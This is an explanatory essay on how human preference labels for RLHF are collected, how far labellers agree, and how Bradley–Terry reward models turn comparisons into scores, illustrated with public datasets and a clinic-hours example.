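Scores can show whether an answer is good, not just whether it is better than another. If a labeller gives answer B a 3 out of 7 and answer D a 1, the developer can see that neither was good. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications are a very coarse form of scoring, as the user judges one answer without seeing another.

Scores are worse than direct comparisons at separating answers of similar quality. In the HelpSteer2 project, labellers rated every answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before they compared the pair. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score, the labellers' combined judgement still favoured one answer.

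A developer can turn scores into comparisons by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner, but this doesn't settle ties. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such converted data performed comparatively poorly. They suspect that people approach the two tasks with different expectations, scoring a single answer against a standard but comparing two answers with each other.

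When they trained one reward model directly on the helpfulness scores and others directly on the comparisons, however, the two formats performed about equally well. The model trained on scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.7% for the best one trained only on comparisons. Training on scores first and graded comparisons afterwards gave 93.7%. These gaps are small, and the NVIDIA team later dropped RewardBench in *HelpSteer3-Preference* because the best models had passed 95% and some of its tasks contained clues to the correct answer. The results do not establish that either format is better for training, but they are a reason to collect both kinds of judgement if a developer can afford it.

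Wang and colleagues also trained models to write out a labeller's reason and then name the better answer. The version trained on full reasons scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for a version trained to name only the better answer. Reasons may still be worth collecting because the people who check the labels can use them to find out why two labellers disagreed.

### Conversations

Many requests take several messages, and an answer's usefulness can depend on the conversation around it. In Anthropic's project, workers chose between two answers at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

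An early choice therefore affects the rest of the conversation. If the hurried labeller chooses B and then asks when to arrive on Saturday, the model replies based on a conversation that already contains the wrong hours. A reply of "9" would match those hours but be wrong.

Bai and colleagues had a larger version of this problem when they collected separate sets of conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better answer, so those conversations tended to improve. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which made the conversations worse as they went on. This was useful for studying how badly the model could behave, but the researchers believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to continue from the better answer instead.

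In another approach, used for HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers see a finished conversation and judge only the last answer. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but NVIDIA did not want ChatGPT's text in the dataset, so it had other models rewrite the earlier answers and left the users' messages unchanged. A user might then appear to thank the model for something it had not done. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of these conversations before labelling began and judged such mismatches to be rare.

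It may also matter whether the person who writes the prompt judges the answers. The writer knows what they meant, but if they have just expressed an opinion, they may prefer the answer that agrees with it, which would reward sycophancy. Lambert treats this as an open question and credits the idea to John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT. Having a second person judge would be awkward in a live conversation because the writer would have to wait for that person's choice before replying.

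### Separate questions for separate qualities

A labeller who gives a single overall preference has to weigh all the qualities of the answers at once. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences. The other is well organised and does what the user asked. The second is more helpful in the narrow sense and the first is much safer, so to pick an overall winner, the labeller must decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more.

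Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, had labellers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm that included violence, financial crime and invasion of privacy. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk of any kind on the list. Labellers then ranked the answers by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. Two answers could both be marked safe, or both unsafe, even if one ranked higher than the other.

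To test the effect of asking about helpfulness and safety separately, the team had labellers give a single overall preference on answers from the first round of the project. Labellers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the single preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the questions were separate. The team also checked a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the judgements made with separate questions, but less than 80% of the single preferences.

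This is probably because some labellers agreed about each quality but disagreed about how to trade one against the other. Practice may also explain part of the difference. Labellers at first found it hard to judge the qualities separately, so the team wrote guides with examples to help them. The developer still has to make the trade-off later, when combining the two sets of judgements in training.

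These questions would also do little to expose the error in the clinic example. B's wrong opening time doesn't closely match any of the 14 harms, so a labeller could reasonably mark the answer as safe, and a hurried one could still call it the most helpful. A separate question about accuracy might have prompted the hurried labeller to check the note again. In HelpSteer2, labellers scored answers for correctness and were instructed to search the internet when unsure.

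### Collecting comparisons in batches

Comparisons are most useful when they involve the kinds of answer the model currently writes. In the clinic example, three of the six comparisons teach the model that an off-topic answer is bad. Once it has stopped writing answers like D, more of these comparisons would teach it very little. Its remaining mistakes are likely to look more like B, and labellers can judge those only if someone collects new answers.

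This is the argument for on-policy data, which in reinforcement learning strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. InstructGPT's data was only partly on-policy even in this looser sense, because most of its comparisons involved answers from models trained with supervised fine-tuning and only some involved answers from models trained with reinforcement learning.

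Anthropic first collected comparisons of answers from an early model and used them to train a reward model. It then had a language model write several answers to each message, usually 16, and used the reward model to pick the best ones to show workers. In the last phase, workers talked to RLHF-trained models, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues report that workers preferred the models trained with this new data, and a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data supported the result. They also caution that the workers had probably improved during the project.

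The Safe RLHF team collected its data in three rounds, each with answers from the latest model. After the first round, the model already handled most of the safety prompts well, so those prompts exposed few weaknesses. The researchers wrote new prompts to attack the model and added the ones that succeeded.

A developer that buys comparisons from a labelling company has to fit this cycle into a contract. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The developer and the company use the first batches to correct the instructions, and the developer may throw much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the model improving. If training goes badly, the deliveries continue, and labellers keep comparing answers from a model the developer no longer trusts.

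Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Much of the public evidence is indirect, such as Meta collecting preferences for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Still, the basic reasoning is hard to dispute, because labellers cannot teach a model to avoid a mistake they have not been shown.

### Public datasets

Most of the data that outsiders can examine directly is in a few public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, named for "helpful and harmless", was the first large one to cover general requests. NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets are much newer and record more about each judgement.

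| Dataset | Comparisons | Labellers per comparison | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | More than 160,000 | One | Chosen and rejected conversations |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 after filtering | Usually three to five | Which answer is better, by how much and why |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | Three to five | Subject area, language, conversation, two answers, overall preference, and up to three individual preferences with reasons |

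About 118,000 of the HH-RLHF comparisons concern helpfulness and 44,000 concern harm. The version on Baselight, a site for sharing data, has two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". It doesn't record why the labeller preferred an answer or how strongly, so anyone who suspects a mistake can only reread the text.

HH-RLHF is now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which reward models trained on it scored no more than 60% on the hardest part of RewardBench, where random guessing would score 50%. Models trained on HelpSteer2's ratings scored above 80%. Wang and colleagues attribute HH-RLHF's low scores to noisy labels, but its answers also came from much weaker models, and NVIDIA was comparing an old dataset with its own.

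For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA combined several people's judgements of each pair of answers. It averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result to a whole number. If those three were more than two steps apart, it discarded the pair, which happened for 10% of tasks. It also left out pairs with an average of about zero, since labellers had no clear favourite. The dataset has 9,125 comparisons if the pairs averaging about zero are included.

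This process removes a lot of careless work, but it can also discard correct judgements about subtle errors. Suppose three people compare A and B from the clinic example. Two notice the wrong Saturday hours and mark A as much better, which NVIDIA records as −3. The third misses the error and marks B as slightly better, or +1. The judgements are four steps apart, so NVIDIA drops the pair from the dataset even though most of the labellers were right. If there were five labellers and three hurried ones missed the error, the three closest judgements would all be +1, and the dataset would record B as the better answer.

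HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same process on harder and more varied material. It covers 14 programming languages and 13 human languages besides English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

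The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. They are off-policy for anyone training a model in 2026, and their mistakes may differ quite a bit from those of current systems.

NVIDIA publishes the individual scores and reasons in this dataset along with the overall preference, so researchers can see when a minority disagreed. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for training, labels the first answer "chosen" if the overall score is negative and the second if it is positive. The code discards the strength of the preference and the reasons, much as happened with Anthropic's eight-point scale.

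### What laboratories keep private

The leading laboratories publish far less about the comparisons behind their current models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. It is also not publicly known how developers divide the latest models' training between human comparisons and AI feedback. A developer that wanted to share its data might be unable to, because labelling companies' standard contracts often forbid it.

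Neither the InstructGPT instructions that OpenAI published nor the reporting on Project Lily shows how many comparisons OpenAI now discards or how it resolves disagreements between labellers. In the clinic example, those decisions could determine whether the model learns that B was the worse answer, learns that it was the better one, or learns nothing from the comparison.

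## How far labellers agree with each other and with themselves

Two labellers who compare the same answers often choose differently. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which they choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 50% is the baseline.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points, and that the unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. All three figures are well above the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers.

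These figures come from different people judging different material, so they can't be used to rank labelling teams. OpenAI compared labellers with one another, while Anthropic compared its researchers with workers who had looser instructions. The Anthropic figure also comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

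Agreement rates depend on the answers as much as on the labellers, because labellers easily agree about an obviously bad answer, like the off-topic one in the clinic example. InstructGPT's large sets of answers probably often included one. Anthropic's workers saw only two answers at a time, and in many cases a reward model had already screened out the weakest. A developer that leaves out ties and weak preferences will also usually get a higher agreement rate from the same labellers.

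Surprisingly, OpenAI's unscreened labellers agreed with each other more than the labellers it had chosen partly for agreeing with its researchers. The unscreened group produced no training data, so they were presumably judging the final evaluations. These often compared a weak model with a much better one, which may explain the higher agreement.

### What 72.6% could mean

Suppose that all comparisons are equally hard and that labellers make mistakes independently. Let p be the chance that a labeller picks the majority answer, meaning the one most labellers would choose if all of them judged the pair. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both miss it:

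agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.836, this gives 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726. On these assumptions, each of InstructGPT's training labellers would pick the majority answer about 84% of the time. This is higher than the agreement rate because two labellers disagree whenever only one of them slips.

Real comparisons are not equally hard, however, and labellers do not differ only by mistake. Quite different situations can produce the same figure:

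| Situation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same taste, but each person slips on 16.4% of comparisons | 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726 |
| 45.2% of comparisons are obvious, and labellers choose at random on the rest | 0.452 + (0.548 × 0.5) = 0.726 |
| Nobody slips, but 83.6% of people have one taste and 16.4% have the opposite taste | 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726 |

Whether more labels help depends on why labellers disagree. If they have the same preferences but sometimes make mistakes, a developer can get better labels by asking more people. If everyone is guessing, asking more people only adds guesses. If their preferences differ, extra labels measure the size of the majority but don't make the minority wrong.

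Labellers' mistakes are often correlated. If two labellers both like a friendly tone and neither checks the clinic's hours, both will choose answer B, and their shared mistake will raise the agreement rate.

### Asking the same person twice

A developer can learn more about why labellers disagree by showing them a comparison they have already judged. If disagreement comes only from slips and guesses, people should change their own earlier choices about as often as they disagree with each other. They should nearly always repeat those choices if it comes from settled differences in taste.

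*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgements. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

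These people had written the questions, so they knew what they wanted, and the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences. Even so, they failed to repeat nearly a third of their preferences three days later. Some may not have reversed their choice, because a change to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat it. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences might be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless thought the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

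People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, no one changed a rating by more than one point. Different labellers still agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but the pattern suggests that each person had a fairly stable standard and that the standards differed. Judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement in RLHF comes from differing standards.

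### The PRISM dataset and a greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) make a much larger claim about inconsistency in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Many conversations were about the participants' values or subjects that divide their communities. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each turn.

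Kirk and colleagues gave labellers no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted to record differences of opinion. They acknowledge that scoring on a slider is more demanding than comparing answers and adds some noise to each person's scores.

In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the PRISM data. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts handled by the same labeller, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median labeller was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs. They conclude that inconsistency is routine, and that developers should find out whether labels express real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

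The software matched prompts rather than answers, so the 56.4% figure does not support that conclusion. A PRISM labeller who gave a good answer 90 and a bad answer to the same prompt 40 was doing what Kirk and colleagues had asked. An appendix to the position paper makes this explanation more likely. About 54% of pairs count as inconsistent when the prompts are only loosely similar, and about 55% when they are identical. If small changes of wording were causing the inconsistency, people's scores should have moved closer together as the prompts became more alike.

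Ghafouri and colleagues' main count is much smaller, at 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%). All but one of these had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In 44 cases, the same model had written both. These 44 are the best evidence of inconsistency in the PRISM data, and some are hard to defend. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game).

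Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", scores from people who had no real opinion to report, and another 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. Some identical answers may have appeared side by side, since PRISM showed two answers from one model after the opening message. Scoring those differently would still be strange, but it would not show that an opinion had changed over time.

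A second dataset, PluriHarms, allows a cleaner test because some of its prompts have roughly the same meaning but different wording. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent apart from wording. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Three pairs is a very small sample, and the result depends on that one researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent.

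A labeller's scores can also shift without changing which answer they prefer. Someone who scores two answers 60 and 80 one day and 75 and 95 the next still prefers the second answer. The evidence shows that a sizeable minority of judgements depend on wording or occasion, but not that most preferences used in RLHF are unreal.

### Error or a real difference

Those who regard disagreement as error can point to cases where taste should not matter. The clinic opens at 10 on Saturdays regardless of a labeller's politics, and cultural differences between labellers can't explain why one person scored the geocache answer both 89 and 15. Independent mistakes should also cancel out when a developer pools many people's choices. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained only on the workers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This may be because pooling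 removed some of the workers' individual mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also found signs of a shared standard. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. The drop would have been larger if the groups had had very different preferences. But all five groups came from one screened team, so the test is little evidence of how much people outside that team differ.

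Labellers may disagree because they want different things, especially when a question has no single best answer. If one user wants two sentences and another needs every step explained, neither is mistaken, so averaging their choices can't reveal an error. A majority vote discards a taste held by 40% of people just as it discards a mistake made by 40% of labellers. PRISM's opening survey shows where to expect such differences. Most people agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their ratings for the importance of value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely.

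*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for real differences in Malaysia, and uses the date of the country's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A labeller from Sabah might reasonably prefer an answer that gives the later date. If most labellers choose 1957, a system that keeps only the majority choice records 1963 as the worse answer, without noting that it was right in another sense.

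Chua and colleagues showed participants three answers to each of 107 prompts on local subjects and asked whether each answer was acceptable. Participants could accept any number of the answers, including none. Three people from a pool of 20 judged the answers to each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people. One set of answers came top on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. The researchers argue that forcing people to choose one answer can create a winner when they would have been content with several.

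The headline figure, that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support, is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore reflects how generous participants were, and is little evidence that they recognised the same answers as good. Participants who accepted two answers may also have preferred one of them. Their written reasons are more persuasive, since they sometimes describe a coherent local or practical point of view behind an answer that would have lost.

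Labellers may disagree because some of them have made a mistake or because they hold different values, and the subject of the comparison is often the best clue to which. The distinction matters a great deal for subtle errors. If only a minority of labellers notice that an answer gives the wrong opening time for a clinic, combining votes can hide their correct judgement. Treating the split as a difference in values would be no better, because it would make the wrong time a legitimate point of view.

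### How the choice of labellers changes the model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these differences carry through to a trained model. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did.

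The team then trained seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings, using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal and White participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings, respectively.

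These differences are consistent but small. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, did the scoring, so a higher score may mean only that a group's idea of emotional awareness was closer to the standard that model applies. The experiment therefore cannot show that one group gives better labels, but it does show that the choice of labellers can affect behaviour even when everyone rates the same answers under the same instructions.

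The way the team combined the ratings made a bigger difference. Each answer had about three ratings, and the researchers trained models on five versions of the data:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with complete agreement | −0.039 |

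Labellers agreed completely on only about 15% of answers. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens safety training. Their comparison between keeping every rating and combining them is not quite fair, because keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 ratings to learn from, while combining them left at most one for each of 1,761 answers.

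The good result for averaging is therefore more informative, because averaging produced no more training examples than using one person's rating, yet its reduction in toxicity was more than 50% larger. Ali and colleagues would emphasise that averaging keeps some trace of the minority's view. But averaging is also the standard way to reduce random error, so someone who thought all the disagreement was noise would have predicted the same improvement. The experiment is a strong argument against training only on unanimous labels, but it does not settle why people disagreed.

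### Repeated labels, clearer criteria and separate models

Asking more people can reduce labelling errors. If labellers err independently and each picks the majority answer 84% of the time, a vote among three will pick it about 93% of the time, and a vote among five about 97%. But this triples or quintuples the cost of each comparison, and it doesn't help where people are guessing or all miss the same errors.

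Showing the same person a few comparisons twice is cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. On a project with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even with 20, a labeller who is really consistent 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%.

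A developer can give more weight to labellers who answer consistently. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how robots should act around people, weights each participant's vote by how consistently they answered 20 repeated scenarios. This should reduce the effect of random clicking, but it gives full weight to someone who makes the same mistake every time.

Removing inconsistent labellers can also change the result in an unintended direction. In PluriHarms, the labellers whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as more consistent rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, they classed labellers as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones could also be classed as inconsistent. Ghafouri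 and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

Clearer criteria help when labellers are answering different questions without realising it. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Each could be consistent with their own earlier choices, so repeated comparisons would not expose the problem. A developer can define the word, or ask about separate qualities, as the Safe RLHF team did. But a rule can also impose one side of a real disagreement. NVIDIA's instruction to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers should make labellers agree more, whether or not users like shorter answers.

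A developer that expects real differences between labellers can record every vote instead of only the winner, which keeps a 2–1 split distinct from a 3–0 result. But three votes give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. Even if 84% of people favour one answer, a random group of three will split about 41% of the time. A developer needs more votes, or the reasons for people's choices, to tell a contested comparison from an ordinary one.

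Training a separate model for each group preserves differences best, but it requires enough labels from every group and relies on people within a group wanting similar things. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, so a model for conservatives or for women would still misrepresent many of them. Tailoring answers to individuals may not improve them either. Under ordinary instructions, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer that used facts about them 39% of the time and the one that did not 42% of the time.

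### Why high agreement can be wrong

Agreement shows that labellers apply a similar standard, but that standard may be bad. Two labellers who never click on links can agree perfectly about answers whose links are broken, and a third who checks the links will look unreliable. Selecting labellers for agreement with researchers has the same weakness, because it favours people who miss the same errors as the researchers.

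To measure accuracy, a developer needs evidence other than the labellers' votes, such as the clinic's note, a working link or an expert's check of the claim. If five hurried labellers all choose answer B over answer A, their pairwise agreement rate is 100%. If a sixth reads the note and chooses A, the rate falls to 67%.

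## How comparisons become a reward

The reward model learns from labellers' choices to score any answer the policy writes. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, after removing the last layer, which normally predicts the next token. They didn't use a model with 175 billion parameters because it would have needed much more computing and its training could be unstable.

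Labellers don't write these scores down, so training has to find scores that would explain their choices. This requires a rule connecting scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a labeller chooses answer A over answer B. The two answers must be to the same prompt, and their scores are r(A) and r(B). The logistic function, σ (sigma), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its formula is σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718.

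| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Chance that a labeller chooses A |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.405 | 60% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The rule also works in reverse. If a share P of labellers choose A, the gap is ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

The rule uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0. One reward model that Wang and colleagues trained at NVIDIA gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard test. A score of −5 from that model means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

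### What one comparison does to the scores

Good scores make the labellers' actual choices probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Multiplying thousands of fractions gives a number too small to work with, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then reverse the sign, so that better scores give a lower total. The result for one comparison is its loss:

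loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower.

Training changes the scores in whichever direction reduces the loss. If P is the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, the slope of the loss is −(1 − P) for the chosen answer's score and 1 − P for the rejected answer's score. Training therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, each with a force of 1 − P. This force is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 when the model gave the labeller's choice an 88% chance, and 0.88 when it gave that choice a 12% chance.

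Labels that contradict the reward model's predictions therefore have the most influence. This helps correct the model when it is wrong, but it also means that a careless mistake on an easy comparison changes the model more than a careful judgement it already predicted.

Training on a comparison changes the reward model's parameters, so it also changes the scores of answers that no labeller has seen. If labellers often choose answers with a friendly opening, the reward model will score such answers higher on new prompts too.

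### Why InstructGPT kept each ranking together

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, because each answer pairs with eight others and 9 × 8 counts every pair twice.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all their rankings into one dataset, each of a prompt's nine answers could appear in eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting those answers too closely and doing worse on new ones. The team instead put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, so they contributed to a single update. This greatly improved accuracy on comparisons held back from training. It also saved computing, because the model could score each answer once and reuse those scores across all 36 comparisons.

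The team averaged the loss over each prompt's comparisons. Without this step, a prompt with nine answers would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four.

### When most labellers miss the error

In the clinic example, answer A gives the right opening hours, while answer B is friendlier but wrong about Saturday. Suppose 100 labellers compare them, and 60 miss the error and choose B. Let P now be the probability that the reward model gives to B winning. The 60 choices for B each push its score up with a force of 1 − P, and the 40 choices for A each push it down with a force of P. The pushes balance when 60 × (1 − P) = 40 × P, which gives P = 0.6. The gap is then:

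r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405

A perfectly fitted reward model therefore gives the wrong answer, B, the higher score, because it is trained to predict labellers' choices and most labellers choose B. Hiring more labellers from the same pool would only make the estimated gap of 0.405 more precise. If 40% of labellers missed the error instead of 60%, A would score higher by the same amount.

Developers rarely collect 100 labels for one pair. They more often train a reward model on one label for each of many pairs, but the same arithmetic roughly applies to any group of pairs that the model can't distinguish.

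The gap between two answers' reward scores doesn't reliably show how much better one answer is. A 60–40 split among labellers could come from two correct answers with slightly different wording, or from a serious error that most labellers overlook. The Bradley–Terry rule gives a gap of 0.405 in both cases. When an error is subtle, the score depends on how noticeable it is as well as how much it matters.

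### Using the strength of a preference

Labellers who notice an error may feel strongly about it, and a developer can use that information. Wang and colleagues recorded strength as m, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and tried two ways of adding it to the loss:

- **Margin:** −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)
- **Scaled:** −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

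The margin loss requires a larger gap between the two answers' reward scores when the labeller's preference is stronger. The scaled loss counts a "much better" rating as if the labeller had made the same choice three times.

Under NVIDIA's guidelines, the 40 labellers who noticed the clinic error should mark A as "much better", and the other 60 should mark B as "slightly better". With the scaled loss, the pushes balance when 60 × 1 × (1 − P) = 40 × 3 × P, where P is B's chance of being preferred. That chance is one in three, and A leads by about 0.69, so the 40 labellers who checked the hours outweigh the 60 who did not. The margin loss would still leave B ahead by about 0.40, because no single comparison can push with a force above 1, however large its margin.

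This works only if the developer trains on each labeller's judgement separately, whereas NVIDIA first combined several people's judgements into one. It also fails if some labellers feel as strongly about tone as others do about accuracy.

Some developers use regression instead of the Bradley–Terry rule, training the model to predict the score a labeller gave to a single answer. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the labeller's. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because the two approaches used different data. Wang and colleagues used the same prompts, answers and base model for both, and collected labels specifically for each method. They tested the resulting models on *RewardBench* (2024), which includes a Chat-Hard category where the model must often separate a good answer from a better one.

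| Training method | Whole test | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between scores and comparisons matters less than using all the information in the labels. The Chat-Hard results support this, since ignoring preference strength lowered performance by about three points. Regression also has a practical advantage because its scores keep the labellers' scale, on which 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below a chosen standard. But if a labeller misses the wrong Saturday hours and gives B full marks, a regression model will learn from that mistake too.

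### What 72.4% accuracy means

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose comparisons were used in training and 69.6% of choices by labellers whose comparisons were not. The training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and how good the 72.4% figure is depends on why they disagreed on the rest. If they shared the same preferences and disagreed only because of independent mistakes, a model that always picked the majority answer would match about 84% of individual choices, so the reward models were well below the achievable accuracy. If they agreed on the obvious comparisons and guessed on the rest, no model could do better than 72.6%, and the reward models nearly reached that limit.

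This kind of test can't reveal an error that most labellers miss. In the clinic example, a reward model that prefers B matches 60% of the labels, and one that correctly prefers A matches only 40%.

### One score for everyone

The Bradley–Terry rule gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. Suppose nobody has made a mistake, but 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. The short answer then scores 0.405 higher, the same lead that B got through an oversight. The reward model cannot represent that the detailed answer is better for 40% of users.

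A single score also forces preferences into a line. Imagine three labellers who rank a brief answer, a friendly answer and a thorough answer:

| Labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Friendly | Thorough |
| 2 | Friendly | Thorough | Brief |
| 3 | Thorough | Brief | Friendly |

Each labeller is consistent, yet the group prefers the brief answer to the friendly one, the friendly one to the thorough one, and the thorough one to the brief one, by two votes to one each time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The rule fits best when all three answers have the same score, which predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the real splits are 67–33.

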